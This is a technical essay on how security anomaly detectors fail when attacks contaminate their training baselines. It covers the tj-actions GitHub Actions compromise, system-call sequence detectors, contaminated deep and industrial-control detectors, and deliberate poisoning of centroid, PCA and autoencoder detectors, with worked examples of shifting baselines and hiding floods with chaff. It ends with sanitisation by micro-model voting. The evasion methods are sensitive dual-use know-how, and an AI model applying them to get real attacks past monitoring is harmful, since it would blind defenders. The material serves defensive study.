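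The attackers did not pursue every victim. Certain replies to those lookups made the backdoor shut down permanently, and iTnews reports that the attackers spent about a month selecting targets and building separate tools for each. A policy learned from a recording made during that month would have allowed the backdoor's contacts but not the attackers' later work, so it could still have interrupted that work.

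### The tj-actions compromise

In March 2025, a baseline recorded before an attack did expose it. GitHub Actions runs automated jobs, such as testing or building a program whenever a developer changes its code. Developers assemble these jobs from ready-made components called actions. Over 23,000 code repositories used one called tj-actions/changed-files, which lists the files that a change affects. According to Unit 42, the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, the attackers reached tj-actions/changed-files through another compromised action that one of its components relied on.

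Esler (2025), in *tj-action/changed-files GitHub action was compromised*, dates the attack to 14 March at 16:57:45 UTC. The attackers attached one malicious change to all 361 tagged versions of the action. Jobs usually refer to a version by its tag, so a job could receive the malicious code on its next run even if nobody had edited the job. The code downloaded a script from gist.githubusercontent.com, where anyone with a GitHub account can publish small files. The script searched the memory of the process that holds a job's secrets and printed the secrets in the build log, which anyone can read on a public project. *Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party GitHub Action, CVE-2025-30066* (2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, lists access keys and private encryption keys among the exposed secrets.

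StepSecurity's monitoring tool, Harden-Runner, flagged the download because the address was not in its baselines of addresses that jobs normally contact. Sharma (2025) reported this the same day in *Harden-Runner detection*. Sharma was writing for StepSecurity, which sells the tool, but GitHub's official advisory, *GHSA-MRRH-FWG8-R2C3* (2025), also credits the company's anomaly detection. By the time Sharma updated the post, several public projects had already leaked secrets in their logs.

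The baseline caught the download of the script but not the theft, because printing secrets into a log requires no connection to a new address. If the attackers had put the whole script inside the action, a network baseline would have had nothing to flag. It would also have missed the actual download in a job whose rules already allowed every address under githubusercontent.com.

A baseline recorded after the compromise would have missed it. If a project had switched on Harden-Runner for the first time that evening, its first run would have contacted gist.githubusercontent.com, and that address would have gone into the baseline along with the legitimate ones. According to StepSecurity's documentation, the tool raises no alert for new destinations while the baseline is still forming. StepSecurity's earlier *Celebrating 3500 GitHub Repositories Secured with Harden-Runner* describes a baseline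 formed from the first few runs, which a busy project could have completed within an hour.

The product can also generate an allow list from the destinations in a baseline. If the project did this without removing the address, the rule would still be there after the action was repaired, as in the shop, and would cover every file that anyone publishes at that address.

The malicious version was active for about a day, between 14 and 15 March, which limits how many learning periods it could contaminate. A team that used the action and began a 14-day recording on a random date in 2025 would have overlapped with that day about 4% of the time (15 possible starting dates out of 365). Of 1,000 such teams, around 41 would have learned the same malicious address. StepSecurity's filter for destinations that are rare across an organisation's jobs can detect an intrusion into a single job, but it is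 much less useful when the address appears in every job that uses a popular action.

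## What does unnoticed attack data do to an anomaly detector?

The damage depends on how the detector represents its training data. Some detectors keep a list of observed behaviour, and one hostile event enters that list much as it enters a learned policy. Others summarise their training data as averages or neural network weights, so it matters how much of the data was hostile. In the cases below, hostile data reaches the detector by accident, because an intrusion is under way during training or because old attack records end up in a file labelled as normal.

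### A database of short call sequences

*A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues, 1996) describes a detector that monitors the system calls of a privileged program, such as the mail program sendmail. It records only which calls follow which within a short window, ignoring details such as which file the program opens. This record is the baseline, and any ordering missing from it counts as a mismatch.

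The researchers recorded sendmail while it handled 112 artificial messages, which produced over 1.5 million calls. With sequences of six calls, the baseline had only about 1,500 entries. In a separate plot of 10,000 calls, almost no new sequences appeared after the first 3,000. Attacks produced small but visible numbers of mismatches. One sendmail attack mismatched in 4.1% of comparisons, and an attack on the printing program lpr in 1.4%. An attack that abused an old mail alias produced the fewest, with 24 mismatches, or 0.3%.

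A later version of the detector stores whole sequences, which makes it easier to follow by hand. Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998), in *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, give the example of a program that opens a file, reads it and maps it into memory (mmap), making these calls:

open, read, mmap, mmap, open, read, mmap

Sliding a window of three calls along this run gives four different sequences. In the second run, the sixth call is mmap instead of read. Suppose the second run is an attack.

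| Sequence of three calls | In the normal run | In the attack |
|---|---|---|
| open, read, mmap | yes | yes |
| read, mmap, mmap | yes | yes |
| mmap, mmap, open | yes | yes |
| mmap, open, read | yes | no |
| mmap, open, mmap | no | yes |
| open, mmap, mmap | no | yes |

If the detector trained on the normal run alone, two of the attack's five windows mismatch and an alarm can go off. If the attack also ran once during training, the database contains all six sequences, and the same attack later produces no mismatches. This fits Hofmeyr and colleagues' definition of a missed intrusion, in which every sequence the intrusion generates is already in the database.

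The contaminated database also accepts runs that appear in neither recording. For example, it accepts "open, mmap, mmap, open, mmap" because each of that run's three windows is in the table. An attacker could therefore change the attack somewhat and still match.

Real attacks would have needed to add only a few sequences to the database to go undetected. Hofmeyr and colleagues recorded lpr on 77 computers at MIT for two weeks and collected 876 different sequences. The printing attack produced 17 that were not among them. If someone had carried out that attack once during the two weeks, the database would have grown by about 2%, which a growth curve would hardly have shown, and the detector would have missed the attack from then on.

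It would make no difference whether the attack ran once or a hundred times, because the method checks only whether a sequence is present. Forrest and colleagues mention that a detector could use expected frequencies instead. But the 1998 version is more permissive, because rare legitimate behaviour was causing false alarms. It can ignore a sequence that differs only slightly from a stored one. If the alarm requires a difference in at least four of ten positions, one recorded attack sequence also prevents alarms for every variant that differs from it in up to three.

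Hofmeyr and colleagues asked how to be sure that nobody was exploiting the system while they recorded it. The one lpr attack they knew of needed about 1,000 print jobs in quick succession, and the system never handled more than 200 a day, so they would have noticed it. They acknowledged that this did not rule out other intrusions. In general, they suggested either watching the live system very carefully or recording in an isolated one, though the record of normal behaviour would then probably be incomplete. They listed the problem among the open questions at the end of the paper.

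They were also more willing to accept missed attacks than false alarms, reasoning that further layers of defence catch what one layer misses. If three independent layers each miss 10% of intrusions, an intruder gets past all three only 0.1% of the time. However, layers that learned during the same compromised week are not independent. Each has recorded the same intrusion, so all three are likely to miss it.

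### Is attack-free training data available at all?

In *Challenging the Anomaly Detection Paradigm*, Gates and Taylor (2006) examined nine assumptions behind network anomaly detection, including the assumption that attack-free training data is available. They found it already implicit in Dorothy Denning's 1987 model of intrusion detection, which builds profiles of expected behaviour from audit records, including any attacks those records contain.

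Gates and Taylor considered the assumption of attack-free training data unrealistic outside simulations. They cited measurements of hostile traffic, including one day at the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory when 138 outside computers each scanned at least 25,000 of its addresses. These scans made up about eight million connection attempts, more than twice the number of successful incoming connections. A detector trained on that day's traffic would learn to treat scanning as normal. Taylor and Alves-Foss, who prepared live traffic to train a detector called NATE, had to screen it heavily to remove such probes.

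The figures depend on counting a scan as an attack. Most scans achieve nothing, and Gates and Taylor note that some organisations regard them as a mere nuisance. A detector that stops reporting scans may be no great loss, but one that has learned to treat a working backdoor as normal is. Still, the argument raises the estimate of how likely contamination is. In the previous section's illustrative figures, the chance that any one machine was compromised during learning was under 1%, whereas a sensor that records all the traffic arriving at an organisation from the internet is practically certain to record some hostile traffic.

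The definition of malicious activity varies between sites. A military network may forbid file sharing between users' computers, while a university may treat it as ordinary. So even a carefully cleaned data set is clean only by one organisation's rules, and a baseline trained on that organisation's traffic may include behaviour that another organisation using it forbids.

Despite this criticism, *Robust Unsupervised Network Intrusion Detection via Federated Learning with Selective Aggregation* (2026) reports that unsupervised network detectors, which learn from records nobody has labelled as normal or hostile, still generally assume entirely clean training data. Masakuna, Yacine and colleagues (2026) make the same observation about the wider field in *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* and propose a way to clean the data first, which a later section covers.

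### Deep detectors in 2022

Researchers can measure the effect by adding known attacks to clean training data. Nkashama, Soltani and colleagues did this in *Robustness Evaluation of Deep Unsupervised Learning Algorithms for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2022), using six neural-network detectors and three datasets of simulated network traffic. They added attack records at rates of 5%, 8% or 12%, trained each detector 20 times per setting, and tested it on separate data.

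The table shows each detector's F1 score, on a scale from 0 to 100, with clean training data and with 12% contamination. F1 combines the share of alarms that are real attacks with the share of attacks that raise an alarm.

| Detector | KDDCUP | NSL-KDD | CSE-CIC-IDS2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALAD | 94.7 → 82.6 | 89.4 → 83.7 | 49.5 → 35.0 |
| DAE | 93.8 → 69.9 | 94.1 → 81.1 | 63.0 → 42.0 |
| DAGMM | 93.8 → 40.7 | 86.0 → 77.7 | 41.7 → 15.9 |
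| DSEBM | 96.7 → 92.5 | 93.4 → 78.5 | 32.9 → 31.8 |
| DUAD | 96.6 → 88.0 | 91.7 → 91.5 | 67.5 → 43.7 |
| NeuTraLAD | 93.7 → 81.7 | 94.4 → 82.1 | 61.7 → 24.8 |

DAGMM had the largest loss, 53 points on KDDCUP. It describes normal data as a mixture of bell curves and has no explicit way to set outliers aside, so the added attack records reshape the curves. DUAD, which repeatedly regroups its training data and drops the parts that look abnormal, lost almost nothing on NSL-KDD. It lost 24 points on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the newest and most realistic collection, where some attacks closely resemble ordinary traffic. NeuTraLAD lost the most on that collection, at 37 points.

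Two of these columns need caution. In KDDCUP, 80% of the records are attacks, so Nkashama and colleagues swapped the labels to make normal traffic the majority. The "attacks" in that column are therefore ordinary connections, and DAGMM's collapse shows the effect of unusual records, not of intrusions. In the last column, DSEBM seems barely affected by contamination, but its score was already low without it. A detector that flagged every connection in the study's split of the data would score roughly 33 to 39.

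An experiment with a single kind of attack is closer to the situation in a learning period. The DAE is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each record and then rebuilds it, and records it rebuilds badly count as anomalies. It was trained on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 with 1% contamination, all of it traffic from a botnet, a group of infected computers under an attacker's control. The DAE no longer detected any of the botnet traffic, but its overall F1 fell only from 63 to 53 because it still caught other attacks.

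They describe this as a backdoor that an attacker could create on purpose. But the training data would look the same if an undiscovered botnet had been active on the network during the recording. The attack in the training data is then the one most likely to continue afterwards, and the detector no longer reports it.

The effect of mixed contamination is harder to predict. After training on data with 5% randomly chosen attacks, the DAE detected more infiltration and SQL injection attacks (which insert database commands into a website's input) than before. It also flagged more harmless traffic, so the gain came from a worse model of what is normal.

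### Industrial control systems in 2026

*Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues, 2026) compares a wider range of detectors, most of them much simpler than the 2022 ones. It uses one data set, from SWaT, a water treatment plant built as a testbed. The data set has 449,919 records of 44 measurements each, and 12% of the records were taken while the plant was under attack.

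The experiment trained 11 detectors on normal records only, then repeated the training with contaminated data. Random injection added randomly chosen attack records, similarity-targeted injection added the attack records closest to the average normal record, and feature noise added small random errors to normal records but no attacks. Each method was applied at 1%, 3%, 5% and 10% of the clean training data, with the lowest level being about 2,800 records. With three repetitions, this gave 396 contaminated runs and 33 clean ones.

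The table lists the detectors by their largest average F1 loss under any of these conditions, again on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Detector | What makes a record suspicious | Clean F1 | Attacks missed when clean | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABOD | angles to its 10 nearest neighbours | 87.4 | 20% | 67.4 |
| LOF | sparser surroundings than its 20 nearest neighbours | 87.6 | 14% | 66.0 |
| KNN | distance to the fifth-nearest training record | 84.8 | 23% | 64.8 |
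| LSTM-AE | a neural network rebuilds 30 consecutive records badly | 88.1 | 20% | 44.2 |
| AE | a neural network rebuilds the record badly | 86.7 | 20% | 30.2 |
| CBLOF | distance from clusters of training records | 75.4 | 39% | 18.2 |
| MCD | distance from a centre computed without outliers | 72.6 | 32% | 12.6 |
| SVM | position relative to a boundary around the training data | 81.4 | 29% | 6.8 |
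| PCA | departure from the main patterns of variation | 81.3 | 31% | 4.5 |
| HBOS | unusual values, one measurement at a time | 77.1 | 34% | 0.7 |
| IForest | how quickly random splits isolate the record | 73.3 | 42% | 0.0 |

The detectors with the best clean scores lost the most. At 1% random injection, ABOD had already fallen to about 31, KNN to 34, LOF to 40 and LSTM-AE to 44. Flagging every record would score about 22 on this data. The isolation forest (IForest) lost nothing, but it misses 42% of attacks even with clean training data. PCA and SVM seem the best compromise in this test, as Ozbek and colleagues also conclude, although both miss about 30% of attacks with clean training data.

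The losses make sense given how the detectors work. KNN, LOF and ABOD score a new record using its few nearest neighbours in the training data. Once those neighbours include attack records, a similar attack no longer looks isolated. PCA and HBOS summarise the whole data set, so a small group of attack records changes the summary only slightly.

Random injection was usually more harmful than similarity-targeted injection at low levels, probably because random attack records cover a wider variety of plant states. Targeted injection caught up for ABOD, KNN and LOF, with severe losses at 10%. Feature noise had little effect, but the experiments covered only one small size of error, so they don't show that a broken sensor in the training data is harmless.

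After each training run, Ozbek and colleagues set the alarm threshold using separate records with correct attack labels. An operator who has overlooked an intrusion has no such labels, so real losses in detection could be larger. However, for ten of the detectors they divided the records at random, so neighbouring moments of the same attack could end up in both the contaminated training data and the test. This imitates an intrusion that continues after training reasonably well, but it probably exaggerates the loss on attacks of a new kind.

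Ozbek and colleagues contrast their work with earlier studies of poisoned detectors in industrial plants, which focused on online learning. An online detector keeps updating its baseline while the plant runs, and an attacker can influence each update. Many plants instead train offline on stored logs and archived measurements, and refresh the model from time to time. Attack data can then enter the training set without anyone manipulating the running process, because a label is missing, the recorded start and end of an attack are slightly off, or somebody merges the wrong files.

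An offline detector's baseline does not change until the next refresh, so one bad file causes a fixed amount of harm, which a refresh from good data can undo. But each refresh is also a new learning period, and attack records left in the archive can enter the baseline again. With online learning, the harm can grow with every update. The next section covers attackers who exploit this.

### How much contamination does it take?

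One attack run is enough to stop Forrest's sequence database from raising an alarm on that attack, whatever share of the recording the run makes up. KNN in the water-plant study uses the distance to the fifth-nearest training record, so it takes five copies of an attack record to stop the alarm. A backdoor that contacts its owner once a night would supply seven nearly identical records in a week. That is far fewer than the roughly 2,800 records in the study's lowest contamination level, 1%, so even that level may be much more than KNN can tolerate.

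For both methods the absolute number of hostile events matters, and a longer clean recording doesn't dilute them. In a detector that works with averages, the share matters. Suppose that the alarm threshold is three standard deviations above the mean, and that the attack always produces the same reading, d standard deviations above the clean mean. If a share ε of the training readings comes from the attack, the mean rises by εd and the standard deviation grows by a factor of √((1 − ε)(1 + εd²)). A little algebra shows that the attack still sets off the alarm if

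d > 3/√(1 − 10ε)

With clean data, d must exceed 3 for the attack to set off the alarm. With 1% contamination it must exceed 3.2, and with 5% it must exceed 4.2. At 10% or more, the attack never sets off the alarm, however extreme it is.

In the web-traffic example from the first section, the intruder's hour of copying files was 10 standard deviations above the mean, in a training period of 160 hours. By the formula, the detector can still catch such an attack if it makes up no more than 9.1% of the readings. If the intruder copied files for 14 of the 160 hours, the detector would still raise an alarm when they did it again, but 15 hours would be enough to prevent the alarm.

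Neural networks don't have this tolerance, even though they are statistical models. The autoencoder in the 2022 study missed all the botnet traffic after 1% contamination, while the averaging detector would have needed nearly ten times as much. A network with enough capacity can learn a small group of unusual records as a second kind of normal instead of fitting them into one average. Masakuna and colleagues attribute the weakness to this capacity, which lets autoencoders easily memorise and rebuild the attacks in their training data. The experiments above don't show what a single hostile record does to such a network, because none tested less than 1% contamination.

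If the training data contains a single attack record, some detectors would probably never train on it. The isolation forest in the water-plant study consists of 100 trees, each built from 256 randomly chosen records out of about 277,000, so one attack record has about a 9% chance of being in any tree. Even at 1% contamination, a typical tree contains two or three attack records. This sampling may be part of why the isolation forest's performance did not drop.

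A learned policy, by contrast, allows a hostile event after a single occurrence. Requiring several occurrences before the tool writes a rule would have kept the shop's Tuesday-night backdoor out of the policy, but it would not keep out a backdoor that runs every night.

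## Can an attacker shift the learned baseline on purpose?

An attacker can shift the baseline if the detector keeps learning after its first training period, as many do because legitimate behaviour changes. Scarfone and Mell warned that an attacker could increase malicious activity slowly. This works because the detector adds each step it accepts to its training data, which moves the boundary of what it accepts a little closer to the planned attack, until it accepts the attack itself.

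Researchers call gradually shifting the baseline "boiling the frog", after the untrue story that a frog will stay in a pot of water if it heats slowly enough. *The Frog-Boiling Attack* (Chan-Tin et al., 2012) applied the tactic to network coordinate systems, which estimate the delay between computers on the internet. Early studies of the tactic used simple detectors, so it is possible to calculate how much effort an attacker needs.

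### The centroid detector

Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, did this calculation for one of the simplest detectors. It turns each observation, such as a request to a website, into a point x with one coordinate per measurement. The baseline is the mean of the n training points,

c = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ)/n

together with a radius r. The detector raises an alarm if a new point is further than r from c.

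In the online version, the detector updates the centre with each new point that raises no alarm and discards any point that raises one. The radius stays fixed, which Kloft and Laskov consider realistic because operators usually set it by hand after looking at false alarms. They warn that updating it automatically would let an attacker poison it too. They also assume that the first centre comes from clean data.

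If the detector keeps all its old data, a new point x changes the centre to

c′ = c + (x − c)/(n + i)

where i is the number of points added since the first training. Each point therefore counts for less than the one before. A detector that must adapt to change usually keeps a fixed number of points, n, and drops an old one whenever a new one arrives:

c′ = c + (x − x_old)/n

The dropped point can be the oldest, a random one or the one nearest to x. A simpler variant stores no points and subtracts the current centre instead of an old point, so that c′ = c + (x − c)/n. In this variant, an accepted point can move the centre by at most r/n, because it lies within r of c. Kloft and Laskov prove that the attacker's best point is always where the straight line from the centre to the planned attack crosses the edge of the accepted region.

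Suppose a detector has two measurements, scaled so that the radius is 1, and a memory of 100 points. The centre starts at (0, 0). The planned attack is at (1.2, 1.6), a distance of 2 from the centre. Only the attacker sends data.

| Points sent so far | Centre | Next point to send | Distance from centre to attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) | 2.00 |
| 1 | (0.006, 0.008) | (0.606, 0.808) | 1.99 |
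| 50 | (0.3, 0.4) | (0.9, 1.2) | 1.50 |
| 100 | (0.6, 0.8) | the attack itself | 1.00 |

Each point is exactly 1 from the centre when it arrives, so none raises an alarm. The attack point (0.9, 1.2) is 1.5 from the starting centre, so the original detector would have rejected it. After 100 points, it is on the edge of the accepted region and the detector lets it through.

### How much does it help to keep old data?

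Let D be the distance that the centre has moved towards the attack, measured in radii. In the variant that subtracts the centre, i poisoning points give D = i/n, so the attacker's effort grows in proportion to the distance. If the detector keeps everything, D is at most ln(1 + i/n). Turned around, the attacker needs at least n(e^D − 1) points, which grows exponentially. (Blaine Nelson and Anthony Joseph had already found the exponential growth in 2006.) With n = 100, the formulas give these figures:

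| Distance the centre must move | Points needed, old data dropped | Points needed, all data kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 radii | 18 | 20 |
| 1 radius | 100 | 172 |
| 3 radii | 300 | 1,909 |
| 5 radii | 500 | 14,742 |

Keeping all the data is a strong defence against an attack far from the boundary, but it also stops the detector from adjusting to legitimate change, which was the reason for online learning. It hardly helps against an attack close to the boundary. When Kloft and Laskov tested 20 real exploits against websites, the detector's centre had to move only 0.06 to 0.18 radii before it accepted them.

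Dropping the stored point nearest to the new one keeps the stored points varied, but an attacker can still shift the centre. In simulations with 100 stored points, the centre moved in proportion to the number of poisoning points. It moved faster when each point had more measurements, and with many measurements this rule resisted poisoning even less than subtracting the centre did.

### What limits the attacker?

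In the example, the attacker supplied all the data. A real detector also receives normal readings, and these bring the centre back. Suppose a share ν of the readings comes from the attacker. On average, the attacker's readings move the centre forward by ν/n per step, and the normal ones move it back by (1 − ν)D/n, because they are centred on the starting point. The two balance when

D = ν/(1 − ν)

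The centre can't move further than this on average, however long the attacker continues. With 20% of the readings, the limit is 0.25 radii. In the example, the centre would settle near (0.15, 0.2) and the attack would remain 1.75 from it, well outside the accepted region. To move the centre by a full radius, the attacker needs more than half of the readings. With 60%, the centre gets there after about 275 readings, of which 165 are the attacker's. (The sentence in the paper that states when an attack must fail has the inequality the wrong way round.)

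However, this calculation assumes that the detector accepts every normal reading. As the accepted region moves, normal readings on the far side fall outside it. The detector discards them, so they no longer pull the centre back, and the drift speeds up. In the example, if normal readings are spread evenly over the original circle, 61% of them fall outside the accepted region once its centre has moved by one radius. These readings would all raise false alarms, which an operator should notice.

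Kloft and Laskov use this as a safeguard. If the false-alarm rate exceeds a limit α, the detector returns to a saved safe state. The centre can then move by at most

(ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α))

on average. For an attacker with 5% of the readings, a limit of 0.5% on false alarms gives 0.058 radii, compared with 0.053 under the simpler formula. So the safeguard keeps the cap almost where it was without relying on the assumption that every normal reading gets in. To measure the false-alarm rate reliably, Kloft and Laskov suggest holding back new training data, for example for 24 hours, before the detector learns from it. The proof also assumes that normal data is symmetric around the centre in the direction of the attack, which real traffic may not be, although the results on recorded traffic were close to the formulas.

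Those results came from ten days of web requests at a German research institute. With 250 training points and no competing traffic, the attacker had to replace between 2% and 35% of the points, depending on the exploit. With normal traffic mixed in, the attacker needed at least 5.5% of the traffic for the easiest exploit and about 15% for the hardest. In simulations, the hardest exploit succeeded with 16% of the traffic and failed with 14%. In normal operation, the false-alarm rate never exceeded roughly 0.5%, so a limit at that level would not keep interrupting the detector.

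Whether 15% is a lot depends on the site. Kloft and Laskov think the cost would probably be prohibitive on a highly visible site. But at a small shop that gets 200 requests an hour, an attacker could reach that share by sending 36 more, which one computer can do easily. The limit gives almost no protection if the detector keeps a separate baseline for each user and the attacker has taken over an account whose owner rarely logs in, because nearly all of that account's readings then come from the attacker.

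### Tilting the normal subspace

An attacker can also shift parts of a baseline other than its centre. Detectors that use principal component analysis (PCA) also learn the directions in which normal data varies. PCA finds the direction in which the data varies most, then the next one at right angles to it, and so on. The first few directions form the normal subspace. The detector subtracts the part of a new reading that lies within this subspace and raises an alarm if the remainder, called the residual, is too large.

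Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, studied such a detector on Abilene, a backbone network with 12 sites. The detector measured traffic on 54 links every five minutes, giving 2,016 sets of readings a week, and its normal subspace had four directions. The attacker has compromised one site and plans to flood a target from there the following week. While the detector collects its training data, the attacker sends varying amounts of meaningless traffic (chaff) along the same route. PCA chooses the directions with the most variance, so the added variance draws the normal subspace towards this route.

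In a small invented example, the detector takes two measurements, the overall level of traffic in the network and the traffic on the attacker's route. Their variances are 100 and 4, and their covariance is 10 because the route is busier when the network is. The detector keeps one direction as normal and sets its threshold at three standard deviations of the residual (the real detector uses a more complicated formula). During training, the attacker flips a coin every five minutes and adds either nothing or a burst of fixed size h, which raises the route's variance by h²/4. The attack itself is a flood 60 units above the route's average.

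| Burst size | Angle between the normal direction and the overall-traffic axis | Residual of the flood | Alarm threshold | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6° | 59.7 | 5.2 | yes |
| 10 | 8° | 59.4 | 15.8 | yes |
| 20 | 51° | 38.0 | 28.7 | yes |
| 24 | 79° | 11.8 | 29.7 | no |

Chaff hides a flood of 60 units by turning the normal direction until it points almost along the attacker's route, so the detector subtracts most of the flood as normal variation. Chaff also raises the alarm threshold, but that alone would not hide the flood. In two dimensions, the direction turns suddenly once traffic on the route varies about as much as traffic in the rest of the network. The attacker never has to send anything as large as the flood beforehand.

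The measurements on Abilene show how little chaff is enough:

| Poisoning | Floods missed |
|---|---|
| none | 4% |
| one week, 4% more traffic on the route | 8% |
| one week, 10% more traffic on the route | 24% |
| three weeks, traffic growing by 5% a week | 50% |

These results are for chaff that the attacker increases when the links at the compromised site are already busy, which requires only information available at that site. At least in the one-week tests, it worked better than random chaff, the kind used in the coin-flip example. Keeping more than four directions in the normal subspace did not protect the detector.

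In the three-week version, traffic on the route ends up about 16% above where it began, but no single week looks very different from the one before. *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors*, a short paper on the same method, reports in its abstract that slow poisoning needs much less chaff than quick poisoning and takes only moderately longer. The study also varied the detector's threshold and found that even small attacks undermine the detector, so the threshold matters less here than one might hope.

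### ANTIDOTE

Variance is easy to manipulate because it depends on squared distances, so a few extreme readings can dominate it. The eleven readings −2, −2, −1, −1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2 have a variance of 1.8. If an attacker replaces both 2s with 30s, the variance rises to 139. The median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the readings from their median, is a more robust measure of spread. It is 1 both before and after the change.

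*Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) builds a detector, also called ANTIDOTE, on this idea. It replaces ordinary PCA with a variant that looks for the directions with the largest robust spread, and it uses a different formula for the alarm threshold. A minority of extreme readings then has little influence on which directions count as normal. The detector loses little accuracy on unpoisoned data and does far better than ordinary PCA on poisoned data.

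ANTIDOTE reduces the damage but can't eliminate it. A median resists extreme readings only while they are a minority, so chaff in more than half of the five-minute intervals would still shift the median. The detector's accuracy also depends heavily on the alarm threshold and on how many directions the operator keeps. Because ANTIDOTE limits the influence of unusual readings in general, it may be slower to learn a legitimate change that first appears in only a few readings.

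### Is an autoencoder harder to poison?

The same tactic may not work on an autoencoder, which has no centre to drag or small set of directions to tilt. Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, tested it on artificial signals and on data from SWaT, the water-treatment testbed that Ozbek and colleagues also used. The detector regularly retrains on new sensor data that raised no alarm. The attacker controls a sensor and sends false readings to both the plant's controller and the detector. The poisoning succeeded on the artificial signals, but only for a small set of attack types and sizes. On the SWaT data, it failed for all ten relevant attacks. They concluded that detectors of this kind are probably more robust than those for malware or images.

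Two years later, an extended study found the opposite for the same testbed. In *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022) selected seven SWaT attacks that falsify a water-level sensor, and poisoning could hide each of them in at least some settings. The simpler of their two methods starts from the normal signal and moves part of the way towards the attack signal. If the detector raises an alarm, the attacker tries a smaller step. Otherwise, the detector retrains on the new signal, and the next step starts from there.

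The detector's window length, the number of consecutive readings it examines at once, affected the results. The table gives the results for the simpler method, with a limit of 300 attempts. Each poisoning sample is a stretch of false signal, not a single reading.

| Window length | Attacks hidden | Poisoning samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 of 7 | 1 to 11 |
| 10 | 6 of 7 | 1 to 31 |
| 20 | 6 of 7 | 4 to 35 |
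| 30 | 6 of 7 | 5 to 39 |

The remaining attack slowly lowers the reported water level until a tank overflows. Poisoning failed to hide it at the longer window lengths only because Kravchik and colleagues had tightened the alarm threshold for it from 0.2 to 0.1. At 0.2, one or two poisoned samples were enough to hide it at every length. They also report that a threshold of 0.05 would have caused no false alarms on this data. So the later result partly reflects a loose threshold, and an operator who tightens it can make some of these attacks impossible to hide.

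The two studies aren't exactly comparable, since one counts ten attacks and the other seven. In the later study, Kravchik and colleagues had no record of the true sensor values during the SWaT attacks, so they recreated the attacks by altering normal data. They also modelled only the three or four of the data set's 51 signals that each attack affected. A detector that monitors more signals might detect the false reading because it disagrees with the others.

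A real plant's controllers adjust valves and pumps in response to false readings, which a recorded data set can't reproduce, so Kravchik and colleagues repeated the test on a simulated chemical plant. The attacker needed additional models to predict how the plant would respond and whether a false reading would shut it down too early. Kravchik and colleagues created four attacks that each end in a shutdown, and poisoning worked for all four, with 4 to 11 samples. Without poisoning, the detector raised 73 to 349 alerts per attack. After poisoning, it raised none for three of the attacks and 71 for the fourth, just before the shutdown and too late to be useful.

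In most of these experiments, the attacker knew the detector exactly. When the attacker didn't, poison designed for a short window usually also worked against a longer one, but rarely the other way round. Across 70 settings, poison designed for an autoencoder never hid an attack from a different type of neural network, though it made the attacks stand out less. Keeping the detector's design private may therefore help, but Kloft and Laskov advise against relying on this because an attacker who can watch the same application's traffic can train a similar baseline.

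Kravchik and colleagues also tested defences. A longer window made poisoning harder but lowered F1 from 84.6 with single readings to between 82.4 and 83.1 with windows of 10 to 40. Running two detectors side by side, with window lengths of 2 and 22, worked better than either alone. On artificial signals, hiding an attack of size 0.5 took 8 samples against the first detector, 5 against the second and 62 against both together. This was one small test with the simpler poisoning method, but it makes sense that a signal that evades two different models at once is harder to find.

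Ozbek and colleagues put attack records straight into the training file. An attacker facing an online detector that trains only on unflagged data must first get each step past the detector. This slows the attacker down, but these experiments show that it doesn't always stop them.

### Baselines that never shrink

Kloft and Laskov's cap depends on normal readings bringing the centre back, which doesn't happen with every baseline. A web application firewall might learn the longest value visitors enter in a form field, accept anything up to 10% longer, and update the maximum whenever it accepts a longer value. If the maximum starts at 50 characters, an attacker can raise it above 1,000 with roughly 32 requests, because 50 × 1.1³² is about 1,056. Even thousands of normal requests in between don't lower the maximum, so the attacker's share of the traffic can be tiny.

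While the tool records, a learned access policy also only grows, but the growth stops when the tool switches to enforcement. An online detector instead gives the attacker another chance at every update, and so does an administrator who regularly turns refused actions into new rules without checking them.

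## Can attacks be removed from the training data afterwards?

An operator can also clean a recording before training on it, which researchers call sanitisation. Unlike ANTIDOTE, which leaves bad readings in the data and limits their influence, sanitisation deletes them. The obvious method, searching for known attacks, misses new ones, which are the main reason to use an anomaly detector. In *Casting out Demons*, Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues (2008) gave a detector a model of known attacks, built from the signatures of the intrusion detection program Snort. The detector then caught 17% to 20% of the attacks in later web traffic, up from none.

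Their own method doesn't require knowing what an attack looks like. It assumes that any particular attack is active for only a small part of a long recording, while ordinary traffic keeps recurring.

### Voting by time slice

The method has five steps:

1. Cut the recording into N consecutive slices of equal length, usually three to five hours.
2. Train a small detector, called a micro-model, on each slice.
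3. Test every packet of the training data with all N micro-models. Micro-model i gives the packet the label Lᵢ = 0 if it finds the packet normal and Lᵢ = 1 if it finds it abnormal.
4. Calculate the packet's score, (L₁ + L₂ + … + L_N)/N, which is the share of micro-models that find it abnormal.
5. Keep the packet if its score is at most V, a threshold between 0 and 1, and train the final detector on the packets that remain.

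Suppose there are 100 micro-models and V is 0.5. A micro-model that learned a kind of traffic classifies it as normal, and all the others classify it as abnormal.

| Traffic | Micro-models that learned it | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary page requests | 100 | 0 | kept |
| an attack lasting 15 hours | 5 | 0.95 | removed |
| an attack that is active most of the time | 60 | 0.40 | kept |
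| a legitimate month-end job | 3 | 0.97 | removed |

The method therefore removes the short attack, but it also removes the month-end job and keeps the long attack.

Let N_p be the largest share of micro-models that any single attack has contaminated. That attack's packets score 1 − N_p, and the vote removes them only if this is more than V. So the method works only if

1 − V > N_p

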